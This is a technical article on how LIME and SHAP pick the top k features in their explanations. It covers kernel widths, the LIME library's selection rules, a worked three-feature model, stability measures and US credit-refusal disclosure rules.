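# How LIME and SHAP choose their top k features, and which formal properties the selections satisfy

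## What LIME and SHAP produce, and why only k features are kept

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each takes a trained model and one input, such as a loan application or a newsgroup post, and assigns numbers to the input's features to represent their contributions to the model's output. A model may have hundreds of features, but the user usually sees only a few, and k is the number shown. Which k features appear depends on the method, its settings and often chance.

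### Masks and additive explanations

LIME treats the model as a black box, sending it inputs and reading the outputs without looking at its internals. The general-purpose version of SHAP does the same, but faster versions for particular kinds of model use the internals. The input whose prediction the user wants explained is called the instance.

LIME and SHAP both remove parts of an instance and observe how the model's output changes. A mask records which parts are removed, using a vector with one entry per feature. A 1 means that the feature keeps its value from the instance, and a 0 means that the method removes or replaces it. For a four-word text, the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) gives the text without its second word. For a photograph, the features are patches of similar pixels, and a 0 can turn a patch grey. In a table of loan applicants, every applicant must have an age, so a 0 replaces the age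 with another one, taken from a reference input or from an average over many reference inputs. With d features there are 2^d masks, over a million for d = 20, so both methods usually try only a sample.

The explanation is a simple formula that approximates the model's output for any mask z:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + φ2·z2 + … + φd·zd

Here φ0 is the value of g when every feature is absent, and φi is the score of feature i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls methods that produce this form "additive feature attribution methods". Additive means that switching feature i on in g adds φi, regardless of which other features are on. Most models worth explaining do not behave this way, so an additive explanation is nearly always a compromise, and the compromise differs between LIME and SHAP.

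### Where the two methods came from

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to help people judge whether to trust a model they could not read, or one of its predictions. LIME samples masks that each remove some of the instance's features, runs the model on each masked version, and fits a small linear model (the surrogate) to the outputs, giving more weight to masks that leave the instance nearly intact. The user of a text classifier sees a bar chart of a few words, coloured by the class each word favours, with the same words highlighted in the document. In one example, a classifier distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, so a reader could see from a few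 words that the accuracy figure was misleading.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) came a year later, also from the University of Washington. Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, share the additive form, and they asked which scores of that form are best justified. They chose the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. The scores add up to the difference between the model's actual output and a base value, the output one would expect knowing nothing about the instance. For example, if a model gives the average applicant a default risk of 0.20 and this applicant 0.55, the scores add up to 0.35. Every feature gets a score, and the 2017 definition has no step for selecting a subset of the features.

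In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey LIME, SHAP and related methods and trace their differences to five choices. For SHAP, they single out the value function, which assigns an output to the case where only some features are known. For LIME, they single out the distribution of the perturbed inputs. The number of features to show is not one of the five, since they define an attribution as a vector with a number for each feature. Their approach is reasonable for comparing the mathematics, but it leaves out a decision that shapes what the user reads.

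### Why the list stops at k

The oldest reason for limiting the number of features is readability. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. They therefore gave LIME a limit, K, and suggested that it could be "as big as the user can handle". Participants saw 6 words per explanation in one of their experiments and 10 in another. They used a constant K and left the study of other values to future work, so these figures are sensible settings rather than findings about human readers. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) uses a model with 100 features as its example of a case in which LIME's explanations are not informative.

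For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-one called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" they relied on, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. The sample is small, but it suggests that many users treat the short list as more or less the whole explanation.

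The law also encourages short lists. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender may not simply tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*). The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The commentary also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason, so on a plain reading, a lender whose model relied on five principal factors would have to disclose all five.

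A related statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, sets a firmer limit. It requires a lender who used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries on the applicant's credit report is one of them. These factors explain only the score, and the CFPB warns that listing them does not satisfy the separate duty to explain the refusal.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and name the factors with the largest shortfall. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar. The two comparison groups can produce different lists, and the choice between them resembles the choice of reference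 data in SHAP. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The applicant therefore receives something close to a set of feature names without scores.

These provisions are current, although the rules around them have changed. The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. A law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists changes to the "effects test" for discrimination, the ban on discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programs, but none to the statement of reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025, one of them about credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Older articles on explainable credit models may still cite both circulars.

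### Selecting before scoring, or scoring before cutting

LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues published it, selects k features and then fits scores for only those k. According to the LIME software's documentation, the function that builds the explanation takes the number of features (`num_features`) and the selection rule (`feature_selection`) as arguments. SHAP instead scores every feature, and the user or the plotting software shortens the list afterwards.

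LIME selects features before fitting its final surrogate. With five features, it finds the best fit using only those five, so some of their coefficients may compensate for features it left out. If the user asks for six, LIME fits again and all of the first five scores can change. A SHAP score does not depend on how many features the user chooses to look at. But after the cut, φ0 and the visible scores no longer add up to the model's output, unless the hidden scores sum to zero. The theorems behind SHAP concern the complete set of scores, so whether a given property still holds for the k remaining features must be shown separately.

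### Top-k sets, score gaps and overlap

The top-k set consists of the k features with the largest scores, in any order. Krishna and colleagues rank by absolute value, so a feature that lowers the output ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. In *SHAP@k* (2023), Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues at J.P. Morgan rank by signed value because they are considering refusal notices, which should not list factors in the applicant's favour.

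Suppose an analyst runs a method twice, with different random samples, to estimate feature scores for a predicted default risk. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Score, run 1 | Score, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Savings | −0.35 | −0.33 |
| Debt | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Short account history | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Age of car | −0.05 | −0.04 |

With k = 3, run 1 selects late payments, savings and debt if features are ranked by absolute value, and late payments, debt and account history if they are ranked by signed value. An analyst who wants to know what drives the model will probably prefer the absolute ranking, while a lender writing to a refused applicant needs the signed one. The lender also has to check whether a higher output means a higher risk of default. If the model predicted creditworthiness instead, the reasons for refusal would be at the bottom of the signed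 ranking.

The score gap is the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest scores. In run 1 it is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 for absolute values and 0.15 − (−0.05) = 0.20 for signed values. If every score moves by less than half the gap, the top-k set cannot change, because the k-th and (k+1)-th scores cannot meet. Between the two runs, debt fell by 0.04 in absolute value and account history rose by 0.03. Both moves exceed 0.025, half the absolute gap, and account history replaces debt in the top three. The signed top three stay the same because no score moved by as much as 0.10, half the signed gap.

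Two measures of overlap are common. The shared fraction, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of features that two top-k sets have in common, divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the size of the sets' union. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses it to compare repeated runs of LIME. Under the absolute ranking, the two runs above share late payments and savings, so the shared fraction is 2/3, or about 0.67. Their union has four features, so the Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.5. In general, if two sets of size k share m features, the shared fraction is m/k and the Jaccard index is m/(2k − m). The Jaccard index is lower whenever the sets overlap only in part, so values of the two measures are not directly comparable.

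Neither measure accounts for the order of the features. Zhou and colleagues point out that two lists with the same top two features in reverse order have a Jaccard index of 1, so they calculate the index separately for the top one, the top two and so on up to five. Krishna and colleagues add stricter measures that also require matching ranks or matching signs. Some overlap is also expected by chance. Two sets of k features drawn at random from d share, on average, a fraction k/d of their features. For three features out of five, that is 0.6, so the 0.67 in the example is hardly evidence of agreement. It would be much stronger evidence if the three features were chosen from 100, where the average by chance is 0.03.

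### A model with three features

A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences between the methods easier to see. It has three features, each present (1) or absent (0):

f = 3·z1 + 5·z2·z3

The instance has all three features present and the reference input has none. Three features allow eight masks.

| z1 | z2 | z3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
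| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Feature 1 adds 3 to the output in every case. Features 2 and 3 add nothing separately and 5 together, as when an alarm needs both a key and a code. No additive explanation can reproduce this table. To match the first row, φ0 must be 0. To match the rows in which only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present, φ2 and φ3 must also be 0. But then g gives 0 for the row in which only features 2 and 3 are present, where f is 5. Any method that uses the additive form must therefore get some rows wrong, and its rules determine how much of the 5 to credit to each of the two features.

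With k = 2, one of the three features must be left out. Dropping feature 1 hides the only feature that has an effect on its own, while dropping feature 2 or 3 splits a pair in which neither has any effect without the other. Features 2 and 3 are also interchangeable in the formula for f, so nothing in the model can explain why a list keeps one and omits the other.

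## How LIME chooses which features to keep

Before LIME chooses its k features, it draws random masks, runs the model on the altered inputs and weights each mask by how close it is to the instance. LIME selects features using the resulting data, so these steps can affect which features it keeps as much as the selection rule does. In the three-feature model, changing the weighting alone can change which two features LIME keeps.

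### Sampling and weighting

To create a mask, Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draw the features themselves. Ribeiro's Python library for LIME does nearly the same for text. For photographs, it keeps each patch independently with probability 1/2. For tables, its *lime tabular* module draws a value for each column separately, using the frequencies in the training data, and sets the mask entry to 1 if that value matches the instance's and 0 otherwise.

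By default, the library draws 5,000 masks for a text or a table and 1,000 for an image. It runs the model once for each mask, which can be slow. Using 5,000 samples on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees in less than 3 seconds, but a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

The weights come from a function called the kernel. In the paper it is

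π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the altered input and the instance, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weights fall off quickly, so only near copies of the instance count. The library takes the square root of this expression, which gives exp(−D² / (2σ²)). A width of 1 in the library therefore does the same as a width of about 1.41 in the paper's formula, a difference that turns out to matter in the three-feature model.

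For text and images, the library measures D as cosine distance, which equals 1 − √s when a mask keeps a share s of the features. The default widths are 25 for text and 0.25 for images, but the text code first multiplies the distance by 100, so both settings give the same weight, exp(−8D²). An intact text gets a weight of 1, a text with half its words removed gets about 0.50, and a text with all of them removed gets about 0.0003.

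For tables, LIME uses Euclidean distance and a default width of 0.75·√d, where d is the number of columns. If every column is a 0 or a 1, D² is the number of absent features, which is at most d. The lowest possible weight is therefore exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41, however many columns the table has. An altered applicant who differs from the real one in every column still counts 41% as much as the real one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that the default width is too large for the explanation to be truly local, and the calculation above supports this for tables of 0s and 1s.

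### The objective and K-LASSO

With sampled masks z₁, …, zₙ, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(zᵢ)·(f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + Ω(g)

The first term is a weighted squared error, which is small when g closely matches the outputs of the model f, especially on the masks nearest the instance. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. The general definition leaves Ω open; for a decision tree surrogate, it could be the depth of the tree. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if at most k coefficients are nonzero and to infinity otherwise. This imposes a hard limit of k features but does not favour surrogates that use fewer.

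Finding the exact minimum would mean trying every set of k features. With 100 features there are about 1.2 billion sets of six, so LIME uses an approximation called K-LASSO. The lasso is a form of linear regression that adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, to the squared error. If λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero. As λ falls, features enter the regression one after another, and the record of which coefficients are nonzero at each λ is the lasso path. K-LASSO follows the path until k features have entered. It then discards the lasso's coefficients, which would understate the scores because the penalty pulls them towards zero, and fits the k features again by weighted least squares without the penalty.

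Zhou and colleagues describe how an algorithm called least angle regression (LARS) computes the path:

- All coefficients start at zero. The feature most strongly correlated with the outputs enters first, and its coefficient grows.
- As it grows, it explains more of the output, so its correlation with the unexplained remainder falls. When a second feature has an equally strong correlation with the remainder, it enters too.
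- The two coefficients then move together until a third feature catches up, and so on.
- If a coefficient returns to zero on the way, its feature drops out and may enter again later.

The features already selected affect which feature is added next. If two features carry much the same information, selecting one weakens the other's correlation with the residual and can keep it off the list.

### The library's three selection rules

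The LIME library offers the lasso as only one of several options for `feature_selection`. Its documentation lists three rules for choosing k features, an option called `none` that keeps them all, and the default, `auto`.

Forward selection (`forward_selection`) builds the list one feature at a time. It fits a weighted regression on each feature alone and keeps the feature whose regression has the highest weighted R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the regression explains. It then tries adding each remaining feature, keeps the best addition, and repeats until it has k features. Choosing six features out of 100 takes 585 regressions, and according to the documentation, the method takes a lot of computation when k is large.

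With highest weights (`highest_weights`), the library fits a single ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, to all the features at once. It then multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value in the instance and keeps the k features with the largest products in absolute value. In a mask, the instance's values are all 1, so each product equals the coefficient.

The third rule, `lasso_path`, corresponds to the selection step of K-LASSO. The code computes the whole path and searches backwards from the end with the least penalty, stopping at the first point with at most k nonzero coefficients. This search can return fewer than k features. If two features enter at the same λ, the path can jump from one nonzero coefficient to three, so a user who asked for two features gets one.

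These rules can choose different features from the same samples. If the features vary independently, each rule reduces to a simple formula, and comparing the formulas shows why. Here β is a feature's coefficient in a regression on all the features, and q is the weighted share of samples in which the feature is present. The table applies the formulas to two invented features of a loan applicant, a debt level that a quarter of the samples share and a citizenship status that 98% share.

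| Rule | Ranks features by | Debt (β = 0.12, q = 0.25) | Citizenship (β = 0.30, q = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weights | \|β\| | 0.120 | 0.300 |
| Forward selection | \|β\|·√(q(1 − q)) | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| Lasso path | \|β\|·q(1 − q) | 0.023 | 0.006 |

The highest-weights rule ranks citizenship first, while forward selection and the lasso rank debt first. Losing citizenship status would change the output a lot, but it hardly ever happens in the sample, so it explains little of the variation there. Forward selection and the lasso favor features that explain variation, whereas highest weights favors features with large estimated effects, even if those estimates rest on a few samples. Neither criterion is obviously right for an explanation, and the documentation does not discuss the choice.

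### The default, and the step from six features to seven

The default setting, `auto`, uses forward selection if k is 6 or less and highest weights if k is 7 or more, so it never uses the lasso. Research papers tend to describe LIME as it was first published, with lasso selection. Zhou and colleagues write that the lasso is "often the default solver for LIME", and *Statistical stability indices for LIME* describes the selection step as "done usually with Lasso technique". Results about lasso selection apply when a user chooses `lasso_path`, but they do not necessarily apply to the default.

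LIME's default k is 10 for text and tabular data, so users who keep the default settings get the highest-weights method. They get forward selection only if they ask for a shorter list.

On a fixed sample, forward selection gives nested lists for k up to 6, with each increase in k adding one feature to the previous set. From k = 7 upwards, highest weights also gives nested lists because it takes the top k features from a single ranking. But the two rules can choose different features, so raising k from 6 to 7 may remove several features from the list instead of only adding one.

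In Lightrun's *Changing the num_features parameter in explain_instance gives very different results*, a copy of a GitHub issue, a user was explaining a classifier with features such as the number of renewals. With k = 5, LIME returned five features with coefficients between −0.41 and 0.34. With k = 10, it returned ten entirely different features, all with a coefficient of 0.0 and most of them sports such as sailing and handball. The user had expected the original five plus five less important ones. In July 2020 another user reported that the lists grew sensibly below seven features, but that zero coefficients appeared from seven upwards. A separate report, Lightrun's *LIME explain instance resulting in empty graph*, describes zero coefficients at k = 20.

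The break at seven fits the change of rule. Some of the sports appear in forms such as "SAILING <= 0.00", which suggests columns that are zero for nearly every customer. Such a column resembles citizenship in the table above. Forward selection skips it, but highest weights can pick it if the full regression gives it a large coefficient. This does not explain coefficients of exactly 0.0, because a rule that ranks features by coefficient size should not choose ten with zero weight over five with nonzero weight. One possible cause is numerical trouble in a regression with many nearly constant columns. The bug reports concern private data, so nobody else can check these explanations.

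For images, LIME's default limit is 100,000 features, which in practice covers every patch, so the selection step removes nothing. The surrogate scores all the patches, and the display function then shows the five with the largest positive coefficients. The image implementation of LIME therefore works in the same order as SHAP, scoring all the features before selecting the top ones.

### What counts as the instance's value in a table

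The `highest_weights` method multiplies each feature's weight by the instance's value for that feature, so for tabular data the result depends on how the library encodes those values. The `lime_tabular` module has two encodings for numeric columns.

By default, LIME divides each numeric column into quartiles, four bins that each hold about a quarter of the training data. A column with only a few distinct values can end up with fewer bins. LIME assigns each sampled row a bin for every column, and codes the column as 1 if the bin matches the instance's and 0 if not. It then draws a number from within the assigned bin, because the model takes numbers, not bins, as input. A 1 means that the sampled value is in the same bin as the instance's value, not that the two are equal. For example, if the applicant is 37 and the quartile runs from 31 to 42, a sampled applicant aged 41 gets a 1 for age.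 LIME labels this feature "31.00 < age <= 42.00", and the score applies to that range.

With this encoding, the instance's row is all 1s, so highest weights ranks features by the coefficient alone. Categorical columns, such as type of employment, work this way whether or not the user turns on binning.

If the user turns binning off, numeric columns stay numeric. The library standardises them by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the instance's value is its distance from the average in standard deviations. Multiplying by this value changes the ranking, as these invented numbers for a loan applicant show:

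| Feature | Standardised value | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Savings | 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| Debt | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Age | −1.5 | 0.08 | −0.12 |

If the user sets the rule to highest weights and asks for three features, LIME keeps debt, savings and age. Income has the largest coefficient but drops out because the applicant's income is close to the average. An applicant with exactly average income would see income only on the full list, unless another feature also scored zero. This makes sense if the question is why the applicant's prediction differs from an average applicant's, but less sense if the applicant wants to know what would happen if their income changed.

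With the unbinned encoding, the library also draws each numeric column from a normal distribution centred on the training mean, not on the instance, unless the user sets `sample_around_instance`. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* notes that the sampled points then lie all over the space of the variables, and only the kernel makes the explanation local. For an unusual applicant, most of the sample may be far away and carry little weight.

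### The refit and the order of the list

After selecting the k features, the library fits another ridge regression on those features alone, unless the user supplies a different regression. The list shows the coefficients from this last fit in decreasing order of absolute value. This order can therefore differ from the order in which the library selected the features.

In the table above, LIME selects debt, savings and age in that order. If the refit leaves the coefficients unchanged, the list shows savings first (−0.20), then debt (0.10) and age (0.08). Forward selection can also pick features in a different order from the list. It first picks the feature that is best on its own, but that feature's coefficient may shrink once related features are added.

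If the features vary independently in the weighted sample, the refitted coefficients do not compensate for omitted features, apart from sampling noise. Words in text samples do not vary independently, because the library first draws how many words to remove. A draw that removes few words leaves nearly all of them present together, so the coefficients of the selected words include part of the omitted words' effect.

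Other rankings are just as defensible. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) lists several for LIME, including the product of coefficient and observed value, and the order in which features enter the lasso path. The R version of the library does nearly the opposite of the Python version. Its highest-weights rule ranks features by coefficient and ignores the instance's values, but its plots of regression explanations multiply the coefficients of unbinned features by their values, according to the release notes (*lime 0.5.4*). The two versions can therefore give different lists of features for the same data, even when both use the highest-weights rule.

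### How the kernel width decides the three-feature model

We can calculate LIME's choice exactly for the model f = 3·z1 + 5·z2·z3, assuming unlimited samples and no ridge penalty. The three features are yes/no columns in a table, each with "yes" in half the training rows, so the library draws all eight masks equally often. Ignoring the penalty makes little difference here, because with 5,000 samples at the default width, the penalty shrinks the coefficients by about 0.1%.

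D² is the number of absent features, so the weight of a mask is a product with one factor per feature: 1 if the feature is present and exp(−1/(2σ²)) if it is absent. The features therefore stay independent after weighting, and each is present in a share

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/(2σ²)))

of the weighted sample. With independent 0/1 features, a least-squares coefficient is the average difference that switching the feature on makes. For feature 1 that is 3. Feature 2 needs feature 3 to have any effect, and feature 3 is present in a share p of the sample, so the average is 5p. The same goes for feature 3. The surrogate on all three features is

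g(z) = −5p² + 3·z1 + 5p·z2 + 5p·z3

The coefficient of feature 1 does not depend on the width, but the other two do.

| Width σ | p | Score of feature 1 | Score of features 2 and 3 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 3 | 4.40 | 2 and 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 3 | 3.11 | 2 and 3 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.57 | 3 | 2.87 | 1, and either 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 3 | 2.54 | 1, and either 2 or 3 |

Feature 1 ranks first at the default width, 0.75·√3 ≈ 1.30, but drops out of the top two at a width of 1. The change happens where 5p = 3, at a width of about 1.11. The model and the instance stay the same, and the user cannot tell from the output that a slightly smaller width would have removed the top-ranked feature from the list.

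The square root in the library's kernel is enough to change the top two features. With the kernel as printed in the paper and the same width of 1.30, features 2 and 3 score 3.22 instead of 2.87 and are the top two. Someone who reimplemented LIME from the paper but used the library's default width would therefore get a different list from the library's.

All three selection rules agree in this example because the features are present equally often. At the default width, they choose feature 1 first, and features 2 and 3 tie for second. In a finite sample, chance breaks the tie, so the second feature chosen can change from run to run. With unlimited samples, features 2 and 3 enter the lasso path together, so no point on the path has exactly two nonzero coefficients. LIME then returns only feature 1 when asked for two features. When features 2 and 3 enter, the lasso coefficient for feature 1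 is only 3 − 2.87 = 0.13, and the refit restores it to 3.

If LIME happens to select feature 2, the user sees scores of 3 and 2.87. The refitted surrogate has an intercept of 0, so it predicts 5.87 for an instance whose actual output is 8. The library reports the surrogate's prediction alongside the list, and a gap this large is a useful warning that the surrogate fits poorly at this instance. The weighted R² of this two-feature surrogate is 0.55. Features 2 and 3, the pair that LIME rejected, would have given 0.52, so the two pairs fit the data almost equally well.

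Binning changes the result further. If the three features were numeric columns, with "present" meaning "in the instance's quartile", each would be present in about a quarter of the samples before weighting and 31% after. At the default kernel width, the scores would be 3, 1.55 and 1.55. The width would have to fall to about 0.58 before features 2 and 3 outscored feature 1. An interaction between two features scores low in such a sample because the two are seldom present together.

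At very small kernel widths, altered copies with one feature missing far outweigh all other altered copies. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that LIME without a penalty then reduces to leave-one-out, which scores a feature by how much the output falls when only that feature is removed. In the three-feature model, removing feature 1 lowers the output from 8 to 5, and removing feature 2 or 3 lowers it from 8 to 3, so the scores approach 3, 5 and 5. The library does not reach this limit in practice. At a width of 0.1, a copy with one feature missing has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²², so the ridge penalty pushes every coefficient to practically zero.

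Even so, people do use widths like that, although usually with unbinned data, where altered copies can lie much closer to the instance. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) sets the width to 0.1 and draws 200 samples per instance, using a different software library. The default for a table with 100 columns would be 7.5. (Kernel SHAP fits a similar regression but takes its weights from a fixed formula, so it has no width to choose.)

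There is no agreed way to choose the width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width for a highly non-linear model, but says that choosing a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, when the user does not know the shape of the model's decision surface. Users usually do not know it, since they turn to LIME because they cannot see inside the model. *Regional Explanations* (2026) raises the related objection that users have no reference for tuning the width unless they know the true local importance of the features.

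Some variants of LIME set the width automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, describes one called OptiLIME, which tries to balance close fit with stable explanations. These goals conflict because a narrower kernel can improve the fit but leaves fewer samples with any real weight, which makes the explanations less stable. In the three-feature model, the weighted R² of the full surrogate rises as the width shrinks, from 0.81 at the default to 0.83 at a width of 1. A user who tuned the width for fit alone would therefore select features 2 and 3 and miss the only feature that has an effect on its own.

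## What is known about LIME's selection in the limit and in repeated runs

LIME draws a new random sample each time it runs, so two runs on the same instance can give different lists. As the sample grows, the scores converge to fixed values. Formulas for these limits show which features LIME would keep without sampling noise. In practice, with 1,000 or 5,000 samples, noise can change which features LIME keeps when their scores are close.

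### The scores with unlimited samples

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, studied the library's default treatment of tables, which sorts each numeric column into bins. They proved that the scores converge to an explicit formula, which simplifies to

βj = (average output when feature j is in the instance's bin) − (average output when it is not)

Both averages use the kernel weights. In the three-feature model, the formula gives feature 2 a score of 5p, the same as calculated earlier. Here p is the weighted share of samples in which a feature is present (0.57 at the default width).

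The theorem assumes continuous columns, a model with bounded outputs, an instance within the range of the bins, and a least-squares fit without the ridge penalty. It also assumes that the user has turned off feature selection, so every feature gets a score. The penalty has little effect at reasonable widths. Garreau and von Luxburg kept it in their experiments, and the scores still matched the formula.

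The missing selection step is a bigger restriction, but in the default setting the formula nearly determines which features are selected. With quartile bins, every numeric column matches the instance's bin in about a quarter of the samples, and the library draws the columns independently. With enough samples, all three selection rules therefore keep the k features with the largest |βj|, provided the k-th and (k+1)-th scores differ. The argument fails for categorical columns and for columns with few distinct values, because these match the instance at different rates.

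The proof gives little idea of how many samples are enough. For ten columns with quartile bins and outputs between −1 and 1, its worst-case bound requires about 3 × 10²⁰ samples to guarantee, with 95% probability, that scores are within 0.1 of their limits. In the experiments, scores already clustered around the predicted values with 5,000 samples.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves a formula for the limit on text. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that for smooth models, an image patch's score resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients add up the model's gradient along a path from a reference image to the instance.

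### Unused features, linear models and interactions

A feature that the model does not use has a score of zero in the limit. This is true even if the feature is strongly correlated with a used one in the training data, because LIME's samples do not reproduce the correlation. An unused feature can still appear on the list, though. If the model uses four features and the user asks for six, LIME has to fill the last two places with unused features, whose scores are only noise.

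The limiting scores are also linear in the model, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. A random forest's scores are therefore the average of its trees' scores. Linearity also limits the effect of a small change to the model. With ten columns and quartile bins, changing every output by at most 0.01 moves each score by at most about 0.14.

The top-k set is not linear in this way. Suppose three features score 3, 2 and 0 for one model and 0, 2 and 3 for another. Their scores for the sum of the models are 3, 4 and 3, so the second feature ranks first for the sum although it ranks first for neither model.

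*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that a simplified LIME can fail to rank a linear model's features by their coefficients. This version draws samples from a normal distribution and weights them by their actual distance from the instance. Each score is proportional to the model's gradient for that feature, but the factor differs between features. For example, the model f = 10·x1 − 10·x2 has two equally steep slopes and ignores eight further features. At a width of 1, the scores for x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the score for x2 was zero.

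With the library's own weights, the kernel width does not affect the limiting scores of a linear model. A feature's limiting score is its coefficient times the difference between its mean in the instance's bin and the average of its means in the other bins. This difference can be zero. For example, if the mean incomes in the four quartiles are 10, 20, 40 and 90 thousand and an applicant is in the third quartile, the other three means average (10 + 20 + 90)/3 = 40 thousand. This equals the third quartile's mean, so income scores zero however large its coefficient is.

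This result is arguably reasonable, since 40 thousand is also the overall average. In a linear model, SHAP also gives a score of zero to an exactly average value, but LIME gives zero to everyone in the bin. The choice of bins can also produce a zero. In one experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg, going from four bins to five brought all ten scores of a linear model close to zero.

When features interact, some widths can make a feature's score zero, even with the library's weights. Take f = 3·z1 + 5·z2·z3 − 3·z2, the running model with one term added. Removing feature 2 from the instance lowers the output from 5 to 3, but its LIME score is 5p − 3, which is −0.13 at the default width, 0 at a width of about 1.11, and 0.11 at a width of 1. Garreau and von Luxburg saw a score change sign in the same way for a model trained on wine data. With decision trees, they found that a feature can get a positive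 score even where the model is flat around the instance, if the output rises in a distant region that shares the instance's bin for that feature.

### Why the scores do not add up to the output

Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores to add up to the model's output for the instance. LIME does not satisfy it, even with unlimited samples and no feature selection. One reason is that LIME bins feature values, so two applicants aged 32 and 41 get the same scores and surrogate prediction if they fall into the same bins on every column. If the model gives them different outputs, the surrogate cannot match both.

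Interactions cause the same failure without any binning. In the running model with all three features kept, the surrogate's prediction for the instance is

g(1, 1, 1) = −5p² + 3 + 5p + 5p = 8 − 5(1 − p)²

At the default width this is about 7.09, while the true output is 8. A narrower kernel reduces the error, for example to 0.07 at a width of 0.5, but the error stays above zero at every positive width.

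Selection makes the error larger. The surrogate with only features 1 and 2 falls short of the output by 2.13, of which 0.91 comes from the poor fit of the full surrogate and 1.22 from dropping feature 3. The user sees only the total. Subtracting the base value and the visible scores from the output gives the exact sum of the hidden scores with SHAP, but with LIME it gives that sum plus the surrogate's error.

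### Ties and near-ties

More samples make the estimates for features 2 and 3 in the running model more precise but do not break the tie between them, so each feature still ranks second in half the runs.

With a small gap, by contrast, more samples do help. Feature 1 leads feature 2 by 3 − 2.87 = 0.13. With all three features in the fit, the estimated lead has a standard deviation of about 0.11 at 1,000 samples and 0.05 at 5,000. LIME therefore puts the two features in the wrong order in about 12% of runs at 1,000 samples and 0.4% at 5,000.

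In forward selection and the lasso, each choice depends on the features already selected, so a swap at an early step can change later selections too. Zhou and colleagues add that the lasso is prone to selecting irrelevant features early in its path.

Columns that are correlated in the training data are nearly uncorrelated in LIME's sample, but they can still indirectly make its ranking unstable. A model trained on two near-duplicates, such as the perimeter and area of a cell nucleus, may rely partly on each. Their scores can then be close, and a different sample can reverse their order.

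### Measuring how much the list changes

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* proposes running LIME several times on the same instance and calculating two numbers. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the selected features. It is the shared fraction, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose ten runs on the running model with k = 2 select features 1 and 2 six times and features 1 and 3 four times. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 21 share both features and 24 share one, so

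VSI = (21·1 + 24·0.5)/45 = 0.73

or 73 on the index's scale of 0 to 100.

The same kind of tie lowers the VSI less in a longer list. If two features are equally likely to take the last of ten places and the other nine are fixed, the VSI averages about 95. Chance agreement also raises the index. The paper's credit-scoring example keeps 7 of 20 features, and random lists of that length would average 35.

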